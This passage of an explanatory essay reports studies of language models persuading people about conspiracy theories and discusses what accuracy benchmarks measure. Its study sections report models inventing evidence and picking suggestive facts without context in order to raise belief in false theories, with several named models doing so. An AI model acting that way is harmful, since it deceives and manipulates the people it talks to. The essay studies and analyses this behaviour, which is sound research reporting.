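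When the model could invent evidence, it was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them, although a fact-check classified 91% of them as false. Instructing it to be accurate cut its success at promoting them by roughly two thirds but had little effect on its success at refuting them.

Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. In many of these, it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and participants' belief fell by 14.4 points on average. But even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as the standard model's without the instruction.

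The standard model has the same parameters in the last two rows of the table, yet it left out most of its false claims when told to. It must therefore have been able to distinguish many of them from true ones, but whether this ability affected its output depended on the task. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited participants separately for each study and withdrew the permission to invent evidence when they added the instruction. They label the third study exploratory.

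A defender of the view that predictions encode only expected text could reply that an instruction to be accurate may work like a textbook-style opening, by making careful text the likely continuation. Plenty of careful text says that chemtrails are ordinary condensation trails, so a model could follow the instruction just by imitating its more reliable sources. The fact-checker, itself a language model with web access, would also have relied on those sources. The experiment shows that the model can separate accepted claims from rejected ones, but not that it could tell true claims from false ones if the reliable sources were wrong.

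True sentences can also support a false conclusion. In the third study, the model still raised belief by about five points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Costello and colleagues think it did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Rewarding the accuracy of each sentence would not prevent this, because the error is in the inference the reader is led to draw.

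A fourth study, with newer models again allowed to invent evidence, found large differences between developers. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. Of GPT-5.2's claims, 3.6% were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. These figures reflect willingness to mislead as well as knowledge, so they don't show that GPT-5.2 knew more than the others.

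### What accuracy scores measure

Tests of ordinary factual questions give a better idea of what current models know. The website Live in the Future gives second-hand results for three models from the first half of 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test by the research firm Artificial Analysis. It reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

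These rates make sense as shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions as the website treats them, because 57% and 86% add up to more than 100%. On this reading, GPT-5.5 would have given a wrong answer to about 37% of all questions and declined about 6%. The models would also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer instead of answering wrongly, which an accuracy score alone would not show.

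Neither figure shows how a model handles a contested claim. An answer key needs one settled answer to each question, and reliable text will usually agree with it. A model that had learned only what reliable sources say could therefore score as well as one that had weighed the evidence. Kalai and colleagues are right that a model can avoid errors by declining to answer when it is uncertain, but a model trained mostly on the forum posts about the seasons might give the wrong explanation with great confidence.
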